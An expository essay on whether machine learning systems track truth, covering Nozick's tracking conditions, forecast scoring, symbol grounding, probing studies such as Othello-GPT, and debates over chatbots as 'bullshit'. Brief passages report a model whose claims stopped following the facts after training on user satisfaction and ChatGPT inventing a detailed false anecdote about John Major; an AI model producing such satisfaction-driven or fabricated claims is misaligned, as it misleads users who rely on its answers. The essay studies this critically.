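# Whether machine learning systems track truth, and why people still check what they learn

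## What it means for a learning system to track truth

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Such a program, called a statistical learner, sets its internal numbers by fitting those examples. Spam filters, many weather models and chatbots all work this way, and many people now get factual answers from them. A familiar objection is that people should check these answers, because training rewards a good fit to data, which is not the same as getting the world right.

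That argument moves from a premise about training to a conclusion about people, and it could fail at several steps. Examining it requires a definition of "getting the world right" that distinguishes it from merely scoring well. Philosophers' idea of tracking the truth provides one. A system tracks the truth on some matter when its answers depend on the facts, so that they would have been different if the facts had been.

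### How training works

Most of these learning systems are neural networks, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as follows. A network consists of layers of simple units, with a number, called a weight, on every connection. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers choose a loss function, which scores how badly the network is doing at its task, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to lower that score. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network does the task well. The loss compares the network's outputs with data, so any truth the weights capture must come from the data.

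A language model is a statistical learner trained to predict text. It computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the earlier ones, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Given "To be or not to", it should put most of the probability on "be". The model writes a passage by picking a likely token, appending it and repeating the process with the longer text.

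Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of websites, books and code, often trillions of words. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with examples of good replies, human rankings of competing replies and, for some tasks, automatic checks of the answer.

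Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. The inference ignores post-training and mistakes the target of training for a full description of what the trained network does. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, and it produced animals that can do algebra. So knowing that a system "only fits data" is not enough to determine whether it tracks truth, and somebody has to examine the trained system to find out.

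### Why low error does not guarantee a true model

A network can reach a low error on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers also measure its error on examples they held back. A low error on those is a real achievement, but it doesn't settle what the network has learned.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They simulated solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million sequences of positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to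 m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of simulated galaxies, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the masses and positions directly, so the search method did not cause the wrong formulas.

Some of that failure came from design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate bins and had to learn which bins lie next to each other, which it did poorly. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to keep small errors from accumulating, and varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use only two, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity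 almost exactly (R² about 0.999). With a hundred, R² for the force fell to about 0.9, and the internal activity best matched the geometry of the orbit, the ellipse that Kepler described before Newton explained it.

The ellipse-fitting network made the better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Someone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have chosen the Keplerian one. Its description is true, since the simulated planets do move in ellipses, but people can answer fewer questions with it than with a law of force. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based network would work in situations unlike its training data. Whether a model is true enough seems to depend on what people will use it for.

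### Nozick's conditions

The best-known account of tracking comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, gives the argument in abridged form. A person S knows a proposition p when four things hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

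Conditions 1 and 2 describe a true belief, which a lucky guesser can have. Condition 3 concerns only the situations most like the actual one in which p is false. Suppose Nozick has strong evidence that a man in his office owns a Ford. The man does not, but a stranger in the same room happens to own one. The belief "someone in my office owns a Ford" is then true and well supported, but it fails condition 3 because Nozick would have held it even if the stranger had owned a bicycle instead of a Ford.

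The case of a man floating in a tank shows why condition 4 is needed as well as condition 3. Without his knowledge, operators stimulate his brain to produce beliefs, including the belief that he is in a tank. If he were not in the tank, he would not believe that he was, so condition 3 holds. But the operators could as easily have given him some other belief, and then he would have been in the tank without believing it, so condition 4 fails. Nozick called condition 3 "variation" and condition 4 "adherence"; as *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* notes, philosophers now usually call condition 3 "sensitivity". A true belief tracks the truth if it meets both conditions.

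Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but replacing "believes" with "answers" turns the two conditions into tests. One is whether the answer changes when the fact changes. The other is whether the answer stays the same when the fact is fixed and something irrelevant, such as the wording, changes. A model fails this second test, adherence, if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but a reworded version with Hamburg, an example given in *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024).

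A fact can reach a language model's answer through its training data or through what the model receives while in use, such as a document, a search result or a measurement. If France had moved its capital to Lyon a century ago, the move would appear in many pages, and a model trained on those pages would answer "Lyon". A model with no sensors can therefore meet condition 3 for well-documented facts, because the people who wrote the text did the observing. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) makes a similar distinction between inherited constraint and live correction. Once training stops, a new change in the world can affect the model's answers only through what it receives while in use.

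Mathematical truths need a different test. There is no possible situation in which 7 is not prime, so we cannot ask what the system would have answered in one. A workable substitute is to vary the question instead of the situation, and check whether the system rejects false statements that closely resemble the true one.

Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, now reject condition 3 as a requirement on knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. They reject it mainly because of cases like the following. George can see his hands and knows he has them, and he would have noticed if he had lost them. He also believes that he is not the handless victim of a demon who feeds him illusions, but he would believe this even if he were, so by condition 3 he does not know it. George therefore knows that he has hands but does not know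 that he isn't a handless victim of a demon, a conjunction the philosopher Keith DeRose called "abominable". Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, reports the related oddity that on Nozick's account a person can know "p and q" without knowing q.

Many philosophers moved to a rival condition called safety, on which p must be true in all nearby situations where S believes it. For judging machines, safety seems less useful than tracking. Someone who announces "no storm" during a settled dry spell, without looking out of the window, has a safe belief. The clash over George is also much less troubling when applied to an instrument. A thermometer responds to the temperature, but not to whether somebody is heating its bulb with a match to fool the reader. Anyone deciding how far to check the thermometer would want to know about that limitation. The objections count against tracking as a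 definition of knowledge, but tracking is still a property that a system can have or lack.

### Reliability and calibration

Reliability is the share of answers that are correct. Some philosophers count a true belief as knowledge when a reliable process produced it. This view appealed to the philosopher Fred Dretske partly because it lets frogs and dogs know things without having to justify them.

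But a method can score well even if its answers don't depend on the facts. Suppose storms come on 2% of days and a forecaster says "no storm" every morning. She is right 98% of the time. On a calm day, her answer meets condition 4, since she would say the same on any other calm day. But it fails condition 3, because she would still have said "no storm" if a storm had been coming.

In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months, the critic G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have got 98.2% by predicting "no tornado" every time. The philosopher C. S. Peirce then proposed a better measure: the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted minus the share of quiet occasions on which the forecaster raised a false alarm (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

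| Forecaster | Correct | Tornadoes predicted | False alarms | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 28 of 51 | 72 of 2,752 | 0.523 |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2,752 | 0 |

Any constant answer scores zero on Peirce's measure, and Finley scores well above that, even though he was right less often than a constant "no tornado" would have been. The score is only a proxy for tracking, because it counts only what happened, not what would have happened. If storms cluster in August, a forecaster who says "storm" on every August day will score above zero without looking at the sky. Comparing her forecasts on stormy and calm August days would show that they are the same.

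Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers turn out correct. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Calibration is useful, but it too can exist without tracking truth. If storms occur on 2% of days, a forecaster who announces a 2% chance of a storm every day is perfectly calibrated over the long run, even though her forecast for the day of a storm is the same as for the day before.

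A stopped clock is exactly right twice a day, but it doesn't track the time, because it would show the same reading at any hour. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high is never right, yet its readings still depend on the temperature. Its owner can subtract three and trust the result, while no such correction exists for the clock. Even a working mercury thermometer stops tracking the temperature below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. A claim that a system tracks truth therefore needs to specify what it tracks and over what range.

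### Three questions that the debate runs together

Arguments over whether a language model "knows" anything tend to mix up whether its words and internal states are about the world, whether its answers depend on the facts, and whether it cares about the truth. An early survey of the disagreement, by Fierro and colleagues, had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More thought that such models could know things in theory, with 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists saying yes. These are opinions from 2024 about much weaker models, and we can learn little from them about tracking. The survey asked about five definitions of knowledge, but not Nozick's. The paper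 lists him as a defender of justified true belief, the view that the Ford case is evidence against.

Words can be about the world without depending on it. Reynolds imagines two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." One is a laboratory using a calibrated assay, whose logs and standards would expose a mistake. The other is a language model working from text alone, which produces the sentence because numbers like that fit the genre. The sentence has the same meaning and concerns the same lead in both cases, but only the laboratory's number would have changed if the sample had been different. Conversely, the depth of a puddle depends on how much rain fell, but few people would call the puddle a statement about rain.

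Weather models show that a system's answers can depend on the facts without the system caring whether it is right. Machine-learning weather models learn from a few decades of past weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) finds that those that forecast a range of outcomes outperform leading physics-based systems on most variables, even beyond local historical records, although critics expected machine-learning models to fail on extremes missing from their data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports the same for record heat, but allows that the models may still have some trouble extrapolating. If the atmosphere had been different this morning, the models would have produced a different forecast, and it would usually have been more accurate than one from a physics-based simulation.

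Caring about the truth does not guarantee that one's conclusions depend on it either. A conscientious juror who has seen only forged evidence wants the truth, but would have reached the same verdict whether or not the defendant was guilty. A language model can have the opposite problem, in that its claims may not follow facts it has access to. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after one model was trained on user satisfaction, the association between its claims and the facts in front of it fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was apparently more because its claims no longer followed the facts than because it had become confused about them.

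## Whether a model's words and internal states are about the world

A sentence can be true or false only if it is about something. If the wind blew the words "snow is white" into a sand dune, nobody would have made a claim about snow, even though a passer-by could read one into the marks. Some critics think a language model's text is like the writing in the sand, and that readers supply all of its meaning. If they are right, a model cannot track the truth, because nothing in its output is true or false.

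### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose that someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads her only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, had the same problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) extends it to language models. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. These vectors capture how words relate to other words, so using them instead of symbols does not by itself connect any word to a thing.

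Harnad's remedy is to learn some words through the senses. As he explains in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), the word "apple" is directly connected to apples for a person who can recognise and handle them. A person needs about 1,000 such words and can learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they can relate the explanations to their own direct experience. A model trained only on text has no such experience, so Harnad concludes that its words have meaning for its readers but not for the model.

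The best-known version of the sceptical case comes from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker wants to get across by using e. Someone who calls out "Open the window!" has an intent that concerns a window. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

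1. To learn meaning is to learn which intents go with which expressions, and intents concern things outside language.
2. A model trained to predict text receives only expressions, which Bender and Koller call "form".
3. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to work out the intents that go with them.
4. So the model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or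 a rope is, so it sends a reply B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story includes a prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually be detected, which has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so they retell the story with an octopus that A might never detect. The intuition that the octopus's signals mean nothing in themselves remains, and better performance can't refute it. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case. They write that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately,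 it might follow that accurate translation does not require understanding.

Bender and Koller themselves limit the argument's second premise. They argue that a model trained on Java programs, without ever seeing what any program does when it runs, could not learn to run one. But they accept that public code also contains unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input, and that a learner equipped to use these would have "partial grounding". They also exempt systems trained on tasks that specify how pieces of text are related in meaning, such as reading comprehension. Most chatbots have had post-training, and many also learn from images, so the argument as they stated it applies to few of the systems people now use. It still bears on pretraining, when models do most of their learning about the world.

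### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) challenge the third premise in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In the account that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, someone names a thing, others pick up the name, and each later use refers to the thing because of that chain. In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Lucy has heard of the mathematician Peano, but her only belief about him is false. She can have a false belief about him only if her word "Peano" already refers to him, and it does because she got the word from people who used it for him.

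A language model's training text has the same kind of history. People wrote "coconut" because there were coconuts, so the model's "coconut" may refer to coconuts even if the model could not recognise one. The writing in the sand has no such history, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that exposure to a name is not enough on Kripke's account, because a speaker borrows the name's reference by *intending* to use it as others do, and a language model may have no intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several replies. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention, since engineers build the model to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp, another philosopher, argues that no such intention is needed, because people can pass on a name by mechanical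 repetition.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries, a view they call "bibliotechnism". A photocopy of a newspaper story about an election is still about the election, even though the photocopier intends nothing. On their view, a model's text likewise gets its meaning from the people whose writing went into it. But they point out that models seem able to introduce new names. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and then name its parts, using names that no earlier writer has used for those parts. Lederman and Mahowald answer that we may credit a model with intentions if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. That may be right, but it gives up much of the comparison's appeal, which was that it explained the text's meaning without crediting the model with intentions.

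Inherited meaning seems to be enough for judging answers. A railway departure board has no intentions, but "Platform 4" on the board still refers to platform 4, and the board is wrong if the train leaves from platform 6. Harnad could agree with this, because he was asking whether words mean anything *to the machine*. A passenger needs to know whether the board is updated when the train's platform changes, and can't learn that from the history of the word "platform".

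David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, objects to the emphasis on the senses. In a 2023 paper that Reynolds cites, he treats them as optional for thought. This is most plausible for subjects like arithmetic, since people don't learn what seven is by looking at the number itself. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill similarly argue that terms like "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have no clear referents and get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, many of which can be found in text. Their argument is less persuasive for words like "coconut", which refer to physical objects. If Chalmers is right, a lack of senses does not rule out thought, but showing that a particular model thinks about coconuts still requires evidence from the model.

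### What training selects for

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", which Coelho Mollo and Millière found researchers using in five ways.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and a sensory or motor representation | "football" and the feel of kicking |
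| Relational | A word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What one speaker means and what another takes them to mean | Asking someone to rephrase |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | A medical program looking up symptoms |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Sensorimotor grounding, in their view, links one representation inside the system to another and leaves open how the sensory one is connected to the world. This objection works against a stored picture of an apple, but it is weaker against Harnad, who asks for the ability to pick out and handle real apples, which does involve apples themselves.

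On their account, an internal state must meet two conditions to be about something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of people and documents. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. This second condition is needed to explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and would never be mistaken. If evolution kept it because it helped frogs catch flies, it represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made an error.

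Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to post-training to explain the selection. When developers train a chatbot to be factually accurate, training keeps the internal states that help it give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A text-only model with the right training could therefore represent rainstorms, and training on images doesn't guarantee that a model represents more than patterns of pixels.

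The account's weak point is its assumption that post-training rewards accuracy. If raters prefer answers that sound authoritative, the same reasoning implies that training has kept some states because they carry information about what raters like. On this account, grounding therefore depends on the details of the reward, and some states in a model could be grounded while others are not. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language. It would at least provide a standard of correctness, since a state that represents rain is wrong when there is no rain.

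The philosopher Quentin Ruyant, by contrast, argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that treating a language model's replies as statements about the world is a misuse of the model. He treats a language model as a model in the scientific sense, like a map, and in his view norms of appropriate use determine what such a model represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a lost tourist misuses it in Brussels. The norms for a language model make it a model of appropriate text, and what counts as appropriate depends on its makers' choice of data and their post-training. Talking to a chatbot, on this account, is a game of make-believe in which the user imagines how a certain conversation would go.

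Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that models represent the world directly. First, many tokens are fragments of words (some models split "undesired" into "und-es-ired"), and a fragment does not stand for a part of the world. Second, models learn from text, not from "worldly" data. Third, their makers call them models of *language*. None of these seems decisive. The individual letters in an atlas don't stand for anything, but the atlas is still about countries. All data are records of some kind, and a network trained on seismograph traces can represent earthquakes as well as the traces. As for the name, if norms come from makers and established practice, then it matters that developers train chatbots for factual accuracy and that many people use them to look things up. Ruyant replies that vendors are encouraging misuse, but at some point a widespread and intended use becomes the norm.

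Whether a conversation with a model is a fiction matters little to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. Ruyant accepts that people can draw conclusions about the world from conclusions about text. The reliability of those conclusions depends on how closely the "appropriate" text matches the facts, and an investigator can test that without settling the question of fiction.

### Reading a game board from inside a model

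Philosophers' theories set conditions for what counts as a representation, and researchers can test some of these conditions. They can check whether a model's internal activity carries information about some property, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from that activity. They can also change the activity and observe how the output changes, because a state that doesn't affect what a model does can hardly be part of how it represents anything.

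The standard example is Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move traps a line of the opponent's discs and flips them to the player's colour, so a square can change colour many times in a game. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or telling it there was a board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

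The researchers then trained probes to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Millière and Buckner describe later work in which Neel Nanda and colleagues also read the board with linear probes, which do little more than take a weighted sum of the activity. Researchers also altered the activity so that it encoded a different colour for a square. The model's next move changed to fit the altered board even though it had received the same list of moves, so it was using the encoded board to choose its moves.

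That intervention matters because a probe is itself a learner, and it might work out the answer from raw traces of the input instead of finding one the model had already computed. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes another check. Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, trained a language model on short programs that steer a simulated robot, together with the programs' inputs and outputs. Halfway through training, the model had the syntax right, but its programs did not control the robot properly. About three-quarters of the way through, it was writing correct programs for more than 90% of the prompts, and a probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal activity. Jin then changed what the commands meant to see whether the probe would adapt to the new meanings, as it might if it were inferring the robot's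 state itself. It did not, which suggests that the language model was keeping track of the robot. Because the training data included inputs and outputs, the result is consistent with Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests.

Othello-GPT is harder to reconcile with their argument, since it was trained only on strings of moves. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a complete list of moves fixes the position of every disc and the training data contained no false information about the board. By contrast, even a million pages about France leave many facts about the country undetermined, and some of the pages are wrong.

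Researchers also disagree about how accurately the model represents the board. Further work, which Millière and Buckner summarise, suggests that Othello-GPT computes the position with a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is usually right. There is also no evidence that it plays out possible future moves to find a winning line. Some of its internal states seem to be about the board, but it remains an open question whether it has anything like a player's understanding of the game.

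### Good directions from a wrong map

In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on New York taxi journeys and tested whether it had formed a map of Manhattan. According to Communications of the ACM, the model produced usable routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its internal state, they found nonexistent flyovers and direct connections between streets. When they added closures and diversions to the prompt, the model started producing impossible routes.

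A road closure directly tests Nozick's variation condition because it changes the right answer. While the streets match the training data, a system that has only learned which turn usually follows which will give the same directions as an accurate map. After a closure, a driver with an accurate map can find another route, but the system may send the car down a street that doesn't exist. Similarly, the model in the planetary study predicted orbits accurately but got the law of force wrong.

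These findings are compatible with the Othello experiments, which tested something different. Altering one square in the model's internal state and watching its next move shows that the model represents that square and uses the representation, while reconstructing a whole map shows whether many such representations fit together. A tourist's sketch of Manhattan can put Broadway in the right place and still include a bridge that doesn't exist. Benjamin Levinstein, one of the philosophers who reported the Othello results, similarly describes language models as having partial models of some parts of the world alongside shallower rules of thumb.

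Studies of toy systems leave open how far this carries over to large language models. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence is already strong. They cite research in which a language model's representations of colours and directions mirror the structure of the colours and directions they represent. But structural resemblances are easy to find, because almost any large set of numbers will match something if one is free to choose the match. A resemblance gives a state content only if the system's success depends on it, as Othello-GPT's legal moves depend on its internal representation of the board. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines what it would take to show this for models trained on text about the real world. Millière and Buckner consider the matter more controversial for these models than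 for Othello-GPT.

Comparing different models offers another kind of evidence. The "Platonic representation hypothesis", proposed in 2024, is that AI models are converging on a single way of representing the world as they become more powerful, even when some learn from images and others from text. A vision model and a language model can have very different training data. If both still place dogs near wolves and far from teapots, one explanation is that both have learned real similarities and differences among the animals and objects that the photographs show and the sentences describe. Quanta Magazine covered the debate over the hypothesis in January 2026.

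However, this kind of agreement between models is weaker evidence than an intervention on a single model. People tend to photograph and write about the same things, so two models could share a structure that comes from human interests. They could also share a mistake. If old photographs and old encyclopedias both show a building that has since burned down, models trained on them may both represent it as still standing.

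### What grounding leaves open

If the defenders of grounding are right, a language model's words refer and some of its internal states represent things in the world. Any adequate theory of representation allows those states to be wrong. Millière and Buckner use a grammatical example to describe how an investigator could detect such an error. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. A probe for grammatical number might show that the model had encoded the subject as plural. If changing only that state to singular makes the model produce the correct verb, that is good evidence that the model misrepresented the subject and that the misrepresentation caused the error. The error can be described this way only if the state was about the subject.

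If a model's answers are grounded, they can be correct or incorrect, but grounding doesn't make any given answer more likely to be correct. Reynolds adds that showing what a system's states are about is different from showing that it can detect and repair a new error, which requires some way for the changed fact to affect the answer. A map of Lisbon that shows a demolished bridge is still a map of Lisbon, but a driver who relies on it won't learn that the bridge is gone until they reach the river.

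## Whether a model can care about truth, and whether that matters

Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, defended the idea in *Deciding to Believe* (1970) by asking why nobody can believe something at will. A woman offered a million pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain may say that she believes it, and even wish that she did. But she can't believe it just by deciding to, because she would know that she had chosen the belief for the money, which has no bearing on where Paris is.

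Philosophers disagree about how literally to take the word "aim" in the claim that belief aims at truth. On a strong reading, believers are in some sense trying to get things right. On a weak reading, a belief is correct if it is true and incorrect if it is false, whatever the believer wants, much as a chess move is legal or illegal whatever the player wants. If some of a language model's internal states represent the world, as the Othello experiments suggest for a small model, then those states can be correct or incorrect in the weak sense without the model caring about truth, as the strong reading would require.

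In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams described two virtues involved in caring about truth. Accuracy is taking the trouble to form true beliefs, for example by checking a rumour before accepting it. Sincerity is saying what one actually believes. A person can have either virtue without the other. A spy may take great care to find out the facts and then lie about them, and an honest gossip may repeat rumours she believes but hasn't checked.

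People often fall short of both honesty and accuracy. In a 1996 diary study by the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues, college students recorded about two lies a day. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) point out in *Beyond Epistemia* that people mistake correlations for causes, misjudge how confident they should be and invent reasons for views they hold on other grounds. Scientists formally distinguish data from inference and conjecture, but *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) describes how often these blur in day-to-day reasoning. Some people also have little interest in what is true. Marco Meyer, Mark Alfano and Boudewijn de Bruin found that indifference to truth and insensitivity to evidence were associated with accepting misinformation about COVID-19.

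Careful people can still form false beliefs. In *Response to Commentators*, Neil Levy defends the view that people often form bad beliefs rationally. Someone whose trusted sources are all wrong may weigh their testimony sensibly and still end up with a false belief. Cabitza and Colombo argue that human knowledge is often reliable because practices such as replication and adversarial review make up for the failings of individuals. If so, caring about truth is only part of why people get things right, and a comparison between people and machines should not assume that it is the whole explanation.

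### Frankfurt's bullshitter and the chatbot

People who complain that language models don't care about truth usually borrow the term "bullshit" from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, Frankfurt argued that a liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits the occasion without regard to whether it is true. In *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether they do. The remark may happen to be true, but the politician conceals that he isn't trying to describe the town. Frankfurt thought bullshit did more damage to respect for truth than lying, because the liar at least recognises truth's authority.

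In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the idea to chatbots. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. It is "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as the politician does, and "soft" if not. One of Frankfurt's examples seems to be soft. Fania Pascal told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She had no idea how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to deceive him about that.

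Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they must come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text. Either way, Hicks and colleagues conclude, ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of what it produces. They accept that true sentences may often be the most likely ones, but a good human bullshitter also says many true things.

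The second case commits the redescription fallacy, since developers also train chatbots to answer factual questions correctly, with varying success. The first case avoids this problem but seems to prove too much, since a rock has no intention to convey truths either. Hicks and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like statements of fact.

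"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about hard bullshit. Developers selected ChatGPT's behaviour partly for seeming like a normal conversation partner. The paper argues that if being selected for something can amount to intending it, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what kind of thing it is. The paper admits that this depends on contested views about minds. It also suggests that the user may be the bullshitter, as when a student hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is right.

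Several critics object that the concept of bullshit doesn't apply to machines. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that Frankfurt's category applies to agents, and Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* stresses that his project was a moral one. We blame the politician because he could have found out about the town. Fisher argues more precisely that indifference may be an attitude, which a thing without a mind can't have. Even if indifference is only the absence of concern, a bullshitter has to *say* something, which on the standard view requires intentions. Wind in the trees can make the sound "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids this problem by locating the indifference in the rewards that developers use in training, which allows a model's output to be bullshit without anyone being a bullshitter.

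### Why a model need not bullshit

Fisher's solution is to define a kind of bullshitting that doesn't require a mind. In her sense, a system bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking question without assessing whether the answer is true. A model that only generates likely words always does this, even when its answers are right. But she argues that a model can stop, and gives an example. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond, though she knew of no such incident. ChatGPT produced a detailed account set in the summer of 1992, in which Major climbed out soaked and smiling. When she asked again in November, it replied that no record of the incident existed. Other users still got false stories from similar questions, so the change wasn't dependable.

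Developers can have a system compare a draft answer with online sources and remove or flag whatever doesn't match before the user sees it. The system can also look the answer up in documents instead of generating it freely, or pass a calculation to a program such as Wolfram Alpha. Hicks and colleagues are unimpressed by such repairs because they think a model with a database will just use it to make its replies more convincing. They may be right about the model's motive, if it has one. But if the reply changes whenever the relevant database entry changes, the user has most of what she wanted.

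Fisher's definition also differs from tracking. She allows that the sources may be poor and the answers false, since people who rely on bad evidence aren't bullshitting. A chatbot that checked everything against a website full of hoaxes would therefore pass her test without tracking the truth. But a model that answers "Paris" from its training, without checking, is bullshitting by her definition, even though its answer depends on where the French capital is. In a footnote she imagines a system that assesses all its answers and releases only the false ones, which would be closer to lying than to bullshitting. On yes-or-no questions, a user who knew about this policy could always get the right answer by reversing the system's answer.

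### Seven fault lines

Other critics think indifference is one of many differences between human and machine judgement. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) divides human judgement into seven stages, matches each with a stage in a language model's operation, and describes a "fault line" at each one. The sixth involves metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking.

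| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Begin with perception and social experience | Begin with text |
| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions in a situation | Split a string into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events, intuitive physics and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
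| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Cannot monitor uncertainty and must produce an answer |
| Value | Have an identity and real stakes in the outcome | Predict tokens with nothing at stake |

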